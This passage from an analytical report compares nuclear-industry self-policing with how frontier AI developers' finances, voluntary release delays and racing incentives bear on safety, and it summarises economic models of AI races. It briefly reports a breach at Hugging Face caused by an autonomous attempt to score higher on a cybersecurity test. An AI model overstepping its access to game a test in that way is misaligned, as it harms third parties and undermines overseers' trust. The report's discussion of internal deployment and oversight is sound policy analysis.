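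The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $600 million. An early three-week inspection would have cost about $20 million in lost output, based on the figures above. A company that thought such damage less than about 3% likely would expect to save money by waiting. FirstEnergy put off the inspection even though it had the incentive that Hausman describes, enough money to act on it and a long future to protect.

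The NRC had given the owner of Davis-Besse extra time before. In 1979 it recommended that the plant install another backup pump for cooling water but let the owner study alternatives. In the mid-1980s, before the pump was in place, equipment failures and operators' mistakes disabled the system that the pump would have backed up. A special inspection team had visited the year before and missed the danger.

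### What self-policing needed

Self-policing worked because an accident at any plant could hurt every owner, however many owners there were. It also helped that most utilities sold power in their own territories, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. The oil spill commission thought an INPO for oil drilling would be harder to build, partly because drillers compete on technology they want to keep secret.

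Concentrated ownership makes it easier to get companies to pay for safety reforms. Suppose, using invented figures, that American reactors are worth $200 billion in total and a bad accident would wipe out that value. Reforming the worst plant would cost $300 million and reduce the chance of an accident by one percentage point, which is worth $2 billion to the industry. With 100 equal owners, each gains only $20 million, so no owner would pay for the whole reform. With five, each gains $400 million, so any one of them would. With 26, the number of nuclear utilities in 2010, each gains about $77 million, so they have to share the cost, as they do through INPO.

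But the improvement began well before the mergers, when there were many more operators, so it didn't depend on the industry shrinking to a handful of companies. If one company owned every plant, it would also have no outside peers to inspect them or to be embarrassed in front of. The industry doesn't need to be concentrated to have insurance or a regulator with the power to close plants, and concentration could weaken the regulator. The NRC could shut Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse for years because other power stations kept supplying electricity.

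### New reactors and their backers

Few companies have been able to pay for a new reactor design. NuScale, an Oregon company, applied for approval of a small reactor at the end of 2016, after spending more than $500 million preparing the application. The NRC's staff finished their technical review in August 2020, and the commission certified the design in January 2023. NuScale could afford the process because Fluor, a large construction company, was its majority owner and the federal government paid part of the cost. NuScale's first customers canceled their project in November 2023 because the expected price of power had risen by more than half. By then NuScale had redesigned the reactor to produce more power, and the NRC approved that version in May 2025.

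Regulatory approval is only part of the cost of a new reactor. Westinghouse, which has built reactors since the 1950s, went bankrupt in 2017 while building four reactors of a design the NRC had already certified. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* nevertheless attributes much of the rise in nuclear costs to regulation, and criticizes advocates who blame the lack of standard designs instead.

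A long review may also make plants somewhat safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licenses took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events. If the regulator spends longest on the plants it trusts least, the true benefit could be larger than the study suggests. However, the study covers reviews of earlier generations of reactors, and some steps could be dropped without losing evidence. Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) proposes ending mandatory hearings, which the NRC has had to hold even when nobody objects to a plant.

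In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to cap its fees. The agency was already getting faster. In May 2024 it accepted an application to build a plant in Wyoming from TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, and it finished the safety review in December 2025. Technology companies that need electricity for data centers have begun funding reactor developers through the wait for approval. Amazon led a $500 million investment in the developer X-energy in 2024, and in January 2026 Meta agreed to help fund reactors from TerraPower and Oklo. More companies can now try to enter, but the leading ones still rely on very rich backers.

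These newcomers don't meet the conditions that made INPO effective. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier 2026), Place, an INPO executive, said that INPO had communicated little with some of them, many of which are developing very small reactors. They compete with one another and guard their designs, so INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements before it can talk to them. Some are building under a pilot program in which the Energy Department, rather than the NRC, authorizes reactors, and INPO had not decided its role there. An accident at any of these reactors would hurt the owners of the existing plants, but a start-up with one reactor has no other plants at risk. As with the Texas oil drillers, the government could require newcomers to carry insurance, and insurers could insist on INPO membership.

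According to *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026), the commission's membership, mandate and relationship with the White House changed more in 2025 than in any year of the previous four decades. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, gave a strong, independent NRC part of the credit for the plants' improved performance. Its *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) recommended "streamlining" the NRC's Office of Investigations and its Office of the Inspector General, which had exposed the agency's concern for FirstEnergy's finances at Davis-Besse.

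## Frontier AI: who can afford to hold a model back

No American law requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model, as it must before it starts up a new reactor. The developer usually decides when a model is safe enough, so voluntary delay matters more here than in the other industries. Most frontier developers can also afford to wait more easily than Bombardier or Cruise could, because they keep selling their earlier models while they prepare the next one.

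### What the leading companies earn and owe

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 46% more than in the previous quarter, according to Euronews' *Anthropic revenue jumps 46% ahead of $2 trillion IPO bid* (2026). By November its run rate, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion, though Anthropic warned investors that growth might slow sharply (Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). Its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public, shows that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). In the first half of the year it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. It also reported a loss of about $80 billion, but this was an accounting effect of its rising value, which increased the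 recorded cost of the notes it had sold to investors.

Anthropic raised another $81.3 billion on November 19 in the largest stock market listing in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which makes the company worth about $1.7 trillion.

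OpenAI is short of money by comparison. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found only about $11 billion of the $20 billion it wants from investors and has postponed its IPO until 2027. Its operating losses are nearly 24 times Anthropic's.

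| Developer | Money coming in | Reserves or recent funding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sales of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | $131 billion, plus $81.3 billion from its listing |
| OpenAI | Sales of about $50 billion a year | About $11 billion of a $20 billion round |
| Google DeepMind | Support from Alphabet, which made $40.6 billion in operating profit in the third quarter | Alphabet's other businesses |
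| xAI | Support from SpaceX, which absorbed it in February 2026 | SpaceX raised $75 billion in June |
| Safe Superintelligence | No product | $3 billion by 2025 |

Training a model accounts for only a small part of what these companies spend. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4 times each year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. But the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024 alone, mostly on experiments. Companies also order chips and data centers years ahead. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $16.8 Billion Revenue Shapes Proposed IPO Debate* (2026), Reuters saw a confidential version of the prospectus that showed at least $518 billion over a decade. If the larger sum were due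 evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $80 billion a year, about as much as it now sells.

Richer companies have mostly absorbed those that could not keep up with such costs. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and Microsoft hired most of its staff less than a year later. Amazon hired the founders of Adept, and Google hired those of Character.AI. Zoox and many small drug companies had similar outcomes, but delay wasn't the cause here. Inflection and Character.AI already had chatbots on the market but lacked the money to train the next model. The cost of staying at the frontier had therefore reduced the number of competitors before any of them had to decide whether to delay a release.

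### Revenue or patient investors?

If a six-week delay pushed back Anthropic's whole growth path by six weeks, then at 46% growth a quarter its revenue on any later date would be about 16% lower, or $13 billion a year at the current run rate. The true cost is probably much smaller, because many customers are still finding uses for models already on sale. Anthropic could manage even the full loss, since its reserves could pay for more than two years of computing without any sales. So Anthropic can pay for a short delay out of revenue, and Google can pay for one out of Alphabet's profits. OpenAI would need its investors to pay, while it is having trouble persuading them to fund its existing plans.

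A company with revenue can also come under pressure not to wait. Investors have valued Anthropic at about 21 times its annual sales, which makes sense only if they expect it to keep growing fast. They might demand a higher return from a company known for holding models back, which would raise its cost of capital. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors would discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public mission. There was little sign of such a discount in November. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78, but it sold them at $83. Investors paid that price even though the prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports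 in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

But Anthropic hadn't promised investors much restraint. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company told them that it would slow down only if the whole industry did, and that it would lose to rivals unless its models helped build the next ones. Investors who believed this had little reason to mark the shares down. Like Alphabet's founders, Anthropic's are protected from impatient shareholders because they keep effective control through a special class of shares. Ford and Volkswagen had the same kind of protection and still pulled out of robotaxis, so it allows patience but doesn't guarantee it.

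Safe Superintelligence relies entirely on long-term investors. Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, started it in 2024 with two colleagues. They planned to make only one product, a safe AI far more capable than people, and to sell nothing until it was ready, so as to avoid commercial pressure. Investors put in $1 billion that year and $2 billion in 2025, when they valued the company at $32 billion. Daniel Gross, one of the founders, left soon afterwards for Meta, which had tried to buy the company.

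Three billion dollars would cover about two weeks of Anthropic's computing at the rate estimated above. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that the gap in computing for research is much narrower than this suggests, because rivals use much of their computing to serve customers. In the same interview he was less sure about releasing nothing along the way, partly because the public may need to see powerful AI to prepare for it. The company's funding shows that investors will pay a well-known scientist to wait, but not that they will pay for a wait at the scale of the leading companies.

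### Models that companies held back

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to hold a model back in February 2019, when it announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. That August, two Brown University computer scientists published a copy they had trained with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the original in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

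Google and Anthropic both had chatbots before ChatGPT. Google had let the public try its LaMDA system only in a small trial. In December 2022 its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that Google faced more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to move more cautiously. This is good evidence that a company with many products takes more care because it has more to lose. But ChatGPT had come out two weeks earlier, and by February Google had announced a rival, Bard. Anthropic finished its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and held it back for safety testing, partly to avoid starting a race. It did not release Claude until March 2023, when ChatGPT was already widely known. Anthropic had raised only about $700 million when it decided to wait, so great wealth does not explain its caution.

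Anthropic held back a model again on April 7, 2026. According to the software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. He thought the restriction necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic let Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and some other organizations use the model to find weaknesses in their own products before attackers could. Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more organizations, according to its page on *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, it began selling a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

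Nine weeks is much shorter than a drug trial, and Anthropic kept selling its other models during the delay. The delay probably helped the public, because software makers could fix flaws before the ability to find them spread. It also favored incumbents among Anthropic's customers, since large technology firms got the best tool for securing software while smaller competitors waited.

On June 12 the federal government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two strongest models. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for some American organizations with the government's approval. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay written while the models were still unavailable, warns against mistaking the suspension for restraint. A proper pause would stop a company from building its next model, and outsiders might not notice it.

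OpenAI stopped some of its work only after an accident. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The breach was part of an autonomous attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A forced pause is weaker evidence of care than a voluntary one, but OpenAI did stop despite flat sales and reluctant investors.

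### Anthropic's steps of November 30

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the most deliberate delay so far, saying the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

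Amodei wanted the six weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's restrictions. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

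Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how fast AI will develop, reached a very different figure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, but thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because staff can still run experiments, improve their methods and give existing models further training, so each day of postponed pretraining delays progress by little more than an hour.

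If Lifland is right, Anthropic should lose little of its research lead because of the delay. It could still lose sales, since a customer choosing a model in the spring will compare the ones available then. The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which is to make the weights harder to steal. Six weeks spent on that could be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing.

In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader questioned whether the pause was real, since Anthropic may have simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would tempt an employee to expose it. A third noted that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a real sacrifice.

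In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) believes that the concern for safety is sincere but argues that a slowdown would also suit the leading companies. Their models have improved faster than the businesses around them, and slower progress would give those businesses time to catch up. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up "revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at its own expense and sometimes doesn't. The 2022 decision clearly cost Anthropic something, but the cost of the November steps will be visible only if a rival gains customers while Anthropic waits.

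### Using a model without releasing it

An AI company can use an unreleased model in its own work immediately, unlike the maker of an unapproved drug or an uncertified aircraft. This internal deployment can include writing code, running experiments and helping to train the next model. Amodei writes that AI companies have used their models for years to make chips run more efficiently and to write the code that filters training data.

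Suppose an unreleased model makes a company's researchers 50% faster. If the company uses it only internally for six months, they will do nine months' work, and the chips that would have served the new model's customers can run more experiments. Delaying a release can therefore leave the company further ahead of what the public has seen.

Of Anthropic's three measures, only the 14-day wait restricts internal use, and it applies only to research on capabilities. It is also the one that Lifland expects to matter more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI speeds up AI research, Lifland estimates, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait recurs with each new model, so its effects accumulate. But Lifland's figures assume that it continues, and Anthropic has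 adopted it only as an experiment. (Amodei has proposed a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.)

Internal deployment also makes companies less accountable to outsiders. Waymo's cars made their mistakes on public roads, and outside cardiologists could study Vioxx using published FDA data. An unreleased model has no outside customers to complain about it and few independent researchers to test it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the safety organization Apollo Research, warned that companies could use highly capable systems internally without the public or governments knowing what the systems could do.

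More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026). The headline of Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, goes further and describes the models as too powerful to release at all. Unlike a drug that is too dangerous to sell, which is worthless to its maker, such a model may still be the company's most valuable research tool, so the company has much less reason to stop developing it.

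### How soon others catch up

Aircraft makers and drug companies that reach the market first can usually count on certification rules or patents to hold back competitors for years. AI developers get much less protection. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of matching a model's score falls by about 36% during a nine-week wait like the one for Mythos. If a company waits too long, customers may be able to buy the same ability elsewhere for far less.

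Companies can also give the ability away. In November 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%. These scores don't prove that Kimi matches Mythos Preview, but the release came within seven months of Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Moonshot, a follower, also chose to make its product somewhat less capable for safety.

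Holding a model back can slow followers too. Competitors can train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation, but only if they can get those answers. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that Chinese developers had begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation harder. A leader that withholds its best model loses sales but prevents rivals from distilling it. The leader can then use the model to widen its lead, but only a rich company can do this for long, since it must still earn enough from older models to pay for the chips.

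A short delay can still be useful. The nine weeks gave software makers time they needed to fix their products before others caught up. A much longer delay by one company would protect the public less and less as rivals reached the same level.

### Do richer developers take more care?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, grades companies on their safety practices. For its December 2025 index, staff collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and an optional company survey. Eight outside experts then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling AI that is more capable than people.

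| Company | Overall grade | Who paid for its AI work at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Investors and customers |
| OpenAI | C+ | Investors and customers |
| Google DeepMind | C | Alphabet |
| xAI | D | Investors, including Elon Musk |
| Z.ai | D | Chinese investors |
| Meta | D | Its advertising business |
| DeepSeek | D | A Chinese hedge fund |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | Its parent's online shops and other businesses |

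The three companies with the richest owners, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, scored below Anthropic and OpenAI, which both still depended on outside investors. Meta's profit that year was many times Anthropic's total sales. Eight companies are too few for a statistical test, and the grades depend heavily on what a company chooses to publish, which may favor good communicators. The grades also don't measure accidents. OpenAI, one of the two companies with the best grade, paused its training after the Hugging Face breach seven months later.

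Anthropic got its C+ before it had most of its money, so it is at least as likely that its good safety reputation helped to attract the money as that the money produced its care over safety. Anyone who compared wealth and care only in late 2026, when the company had more than $200 billion, might miss the first possibility.

Amodei describes one way competition can spread good practice. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety measure, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become much more interested in the measure. He also argues that the method works best for the leading company. Both claims come from an interested party, and Mowshowitz objects that a company which stays in front also speeds up the race. But if the method works even a little, it works because recruits have several good offers, and a monopolist would have no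 such reason to listen to recruits who turned it down.

### Could they pay for the damage?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet have far more money than the small Texas drillers whose lack of assets made them careless. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a law article on whether insurers can make companies safer, finds little judgment-proofness (inability to pay damages in full) among the major AI developers, but finds other reasons why they may take too little care. They are racing for market share. Safety research costs money up front, and much of the benefit goes to competitors. As in the nuclear industry, one company's accident could damage the reputation of all of them, and no single company has enough reason to prevent that. Trout also suspects that the founders of young companies are too optimistic.

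Anthropic's $212 billion in cash and listing proceeds could pay for an accident costing $10 billion twenty times over, so in Shavell's model it should take full care to prevent one. This comparison slightly overstates its ability to pay, since after a bad accident it might lose customers while still owing its suppliers for computing. But even the richest developer is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay for the harm, against the risks to humanity that Anthropic described to investors, just as nuclear operators are against a catastrophe.

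Trout proposes that governments require AI developers to insure against catastrophic accidents. A specialized insurer would cover a few major companies, ideally as a mutual that they own together, like the one American nuclear utilities have. The rule would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they cover, because they transfer no risk to an outsider who would check on the company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the idea, although the company did not fund the research. Nuclear utilities let one another's staff inspect them, but AI developers compete on the methods an inspector would need to see, so an insurer would probably need a legal right to examine their models, including unreleased ones.

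## Models of an AI race: does the number of companies matter?

If AI developers take too little care because they are racing, as Trout suspects, a race with fewer companies might be safer. Economists and other researchers have built mathematical models of the problem. In most of them, a single developer is the most cautious, but whether two are better than five depends on the model.

### The original argument

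The claim that more competitors means less caution goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Teams also have a level of enmity e toward each other, from 0 (a team would be just as happy if a rival succeeded) to 1 (a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

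Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ and e are both 1, two teams choose s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%, while five teams choose s = 1/5 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Safety falls as teams are added because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from its own carelessness.

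The result can reverse when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Strong teams then take few risks, so the danger comes from races that a weak team wins, and a weak winner is less likely when there are many teams. With e at 0.5 and µ at 1, the formula gives a 56% chance of disaster for two teams and 72% for five. With µ at 6, meaning capability matters much more than cutting corners, the chance is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that encouraging teams to merge would usually help.

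### How long a racing company will wait

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the idea to delay. Its model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. More of this research shortens the period but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any company ruins them all. If there is none, every company keeps its ordinary business and one wins a large commercial prize. The earlier a company reaches the more advanced AI, the better its chance of winning.

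A racing company accepts one more month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

- V is the risk that would disappear if the whole industry waited another month. Gan measures it as cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the period.
- N is the number of companies.
- r is the return a company gives up by waiting a month. Gan sets it at 0.25%, or 3% a year.
- κ (kappa) measures how much an early arrival helps to win the prize. At Gan's value of 0.075, a year's lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.
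- π is the prize's share of everything the companies would be worth together at the end, which Gan sets at half for three companies.

With three companies the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Suppose the three are level, so each has a one-in-three chance of the prize. A company that waits a month alone lowers its chance by about 1.7 percentage points. Because the prize is worth three times its ordinary business, this reduces what it expects to have at the end by 2.5%. The lost return adds 0.25%, for a total of 2.75%. But a company waiting alone removes only a third of V, so V must be at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, for the month to be worthwhile.

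If a common rule makes every company wait, none of them falls behind. The only cost is the lost return, so a month's delay is worthwhile whenever V is at least 0.25%. When companies are racing, the threshold is 33 times higher.

| | V needed for another month | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
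| Two companies racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then chose κ so that three companies would spend half their computing on research. The model therefore shows what would happen if companies raced this hard, but it isn't evidence that they do. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, so the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

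With one company, the formula reduces to V ≥ r, the same as under the common rule. Going from three companies to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 points, and going from two to one lowers it by another 47. A binding rule lowers the chance as much as a monopoly does without removing any company, so the model supports a rule much more strongly than it supports letting the market shrink from three companies to two. But the rule in the table nearly stops capability research for years. The best rule that delays AI by no more than 12 months would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe, only slightly lower than with two companies racing.

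Gan's 3% a year is also a very low required return. Large firms put their cost of capital at about 8%, and venture investors ask for far more. With the rest of the formula unchanged, V would have to be 9.5% for three companies that need 8% a year, and 13.8% for three that need 25%. Companies with a lower required return are more willing to wait, but competition for the prize adds 7.5 percentage points to V whatever return they require.

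One company can do little on its own, which bears on Anthropic's delay in November. If one of three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Rivals can even speed up in response. When N companies are nearly level and one holds back a little, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times a company's ordinary business. This condition always holds with two companies, but with four the prize must be worth more than eight times the ordinary business.

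Requiring more safety research also has a limited effect. If all three companies had to spend 25% of their computing on safety instead of 5%, they would feel safer and race harder, raising capability research to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. The White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, would not change the threshold.

### When another rival makes companies slow down

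Gan's main figures rely on the assumption that if a company joins the race and everyone keeps the same pace, total risk stays the same and each company causes a smaller share of it. That gives each company a weaker reason to slow down. But if every company trains its own frontier model, a new company probably makes an accident more likely.

Gan therefore also fixes the risk per company. A company's delay then removes the same amount of risk however many rivals it has, while a month's lead wins less of the prize when there are more rivals. On Gan's formula, the V a company requires is 7.5% with two companies, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. So beyond three companies, each may slow down a little as others enter. Total risk still rises with the number of companies in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five, because more companies contribute to it.

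Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found, more surprisingly, that two is the worst number of competitors. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses, so a player with tighter restrictions than the rest is no safer and has an incentive to loosen its own to match. In any stable outcome, all players therefore choose the same level.

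The fear of being destroyed keeps players from loosening further, and that fear doesn't shrink when there are more players. The reward for loosening does, because a small advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. Polborn's worked example assumes that being 1% stronger raises a player's odds against each rival by about a third, and that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. The chance of catastrophe is then 42% with two players, 39% with three, 32% with five and 21% with ten. A lone developer takes no risk, because it has nobody to beat.

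These are the safest stable outcomes. The outcome where every player is as reckless as possible is always stable too, since nobody gains by being the only careful one. The result also requires that players don't value winning more than they fear catastrophe.

The results depend on whether an extra company takes over part of the danger that each existing company causes. If it does, as in Gan's main version, every company becomes less careful. If it doesn't, an extra rival can make each company slow down, though it may also bring new dangers. Real accidents seem closer to the second assumption, because having more competitors doesn't make a company that trains a dangerous model any less dangerous. If so, a merger that reduces three developers to two has an uncertain effect on how carefully each behaves. Boeing and Airbus show that two companies can be enough for a damaging race.

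In Polborn's model, how eager the companies are to win matters more than how many there are, because the most eager one sets the pace for everyone. Removing a cautious company therefore doesn't help. However, *To regulate or not* (2019) finds that larger races are more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. If each developer independently had a one-in-five chance of being willing to cut corners, the chance that at least one was willing would be 36% with two developers and 67% with five.

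### Does money buy safety or speed?

Polborn has since worked on another model, about dividing up money and computing rather than choosing restrictions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. A company can't spend the same resources on both speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. In Gan's model, by contrast, each new company brings its own computing.

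In the model, a company can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, the likely harm outweighs the prize, but companies race anyway. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explained that a company that stayed out would also suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well "hope to be the one that wins".

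Extra resources for each company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety changes at this number of companies. More money can lower the risk when there are few companies, because they spend enough of it on safety, but it makes a crowded race more dangerous. Of all these models' results, this one comes closest to the claim that deep pockets make a concentrated industry safer. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. But the result concerns how companies choose to divide their money, which outsiders would find hard to check. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see value in a cautious public AGI project, which could improve safety even though it would add a competitor.

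Competition can help with more ordinary failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the AI supply chain and finds that competition among companies that use a developer's models generally raises investment in safety. The paper's model leaves out catastrophic risks and competition among the developers themselves.

### When two rivals hold back

In most of these models, companies choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. There is no danger until AI gets ahead of what safety knowledge can handle, and then both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

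Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows as its own AI advances at full speed, and β the rate at which it shrinks as the rival's does. A company that slows to the speed of safety gives up a fraction 1 − g of its progress. If both slow down, each loses profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If only one does, it loses (1 − g)α. Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, and safety advances at half of top speed. The two thresholds are then 5% and 10% a year:

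- If racing brings a yearly risk of disaster below 5%, the companies race, because even an agreed slowdown costs them more than the danger does.
- Between 5% and 10%, each will hold back if it expects the other to, and will race if it doesn't.
- Above 10%, racing forever is no longer a stable outcome, since a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't.

When the two companies do hold back, the one in front waits for the other to catch up, and both then advance AI only as fast as safety research allows. If AI is already too far ahead of safety, they would lose too much by waiting, so they race. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. Patience does too if the danger grows as AI gets further ahead, because patient companies care more about the worse risks that come later. In that case, patient capital can help keep a race slow, although a company's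 patience doesn't help if it expects its rival to race.

In the middle range, each company holds back because cheating would start a race. Secrecy weakens that threat. Suppose a company can use a model internally for six months before its rival finds out. If it goes at full speed, with safety advancing half as fast, it gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before the rival can respond. If the hidden period is too long, cheating becomes worthwhile and neither company can trust the other. AI companies already use unreleased models for months, which is a direct obstacle to restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organization METR, track progress inside the companies. They study only two companies, so their results don't show whether five could keep the same bargain.

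Gan's model allows a more radical form of openness, in which every company publishes its capability findings at once. All of them would then work from the same frontier, so none could arrive first and the prize would no longer reward speed. Companies would also lose their reasons for ignoring part of the risk. Normally, a company that slows down bears a full month's delay but removes only its own share of the danger. With a common frontier, its cutback would delay everyone slightly and reduce everyone's danger in the same proportion. It would therefore accept delay whenever V is at least r, as it would under a common rule.

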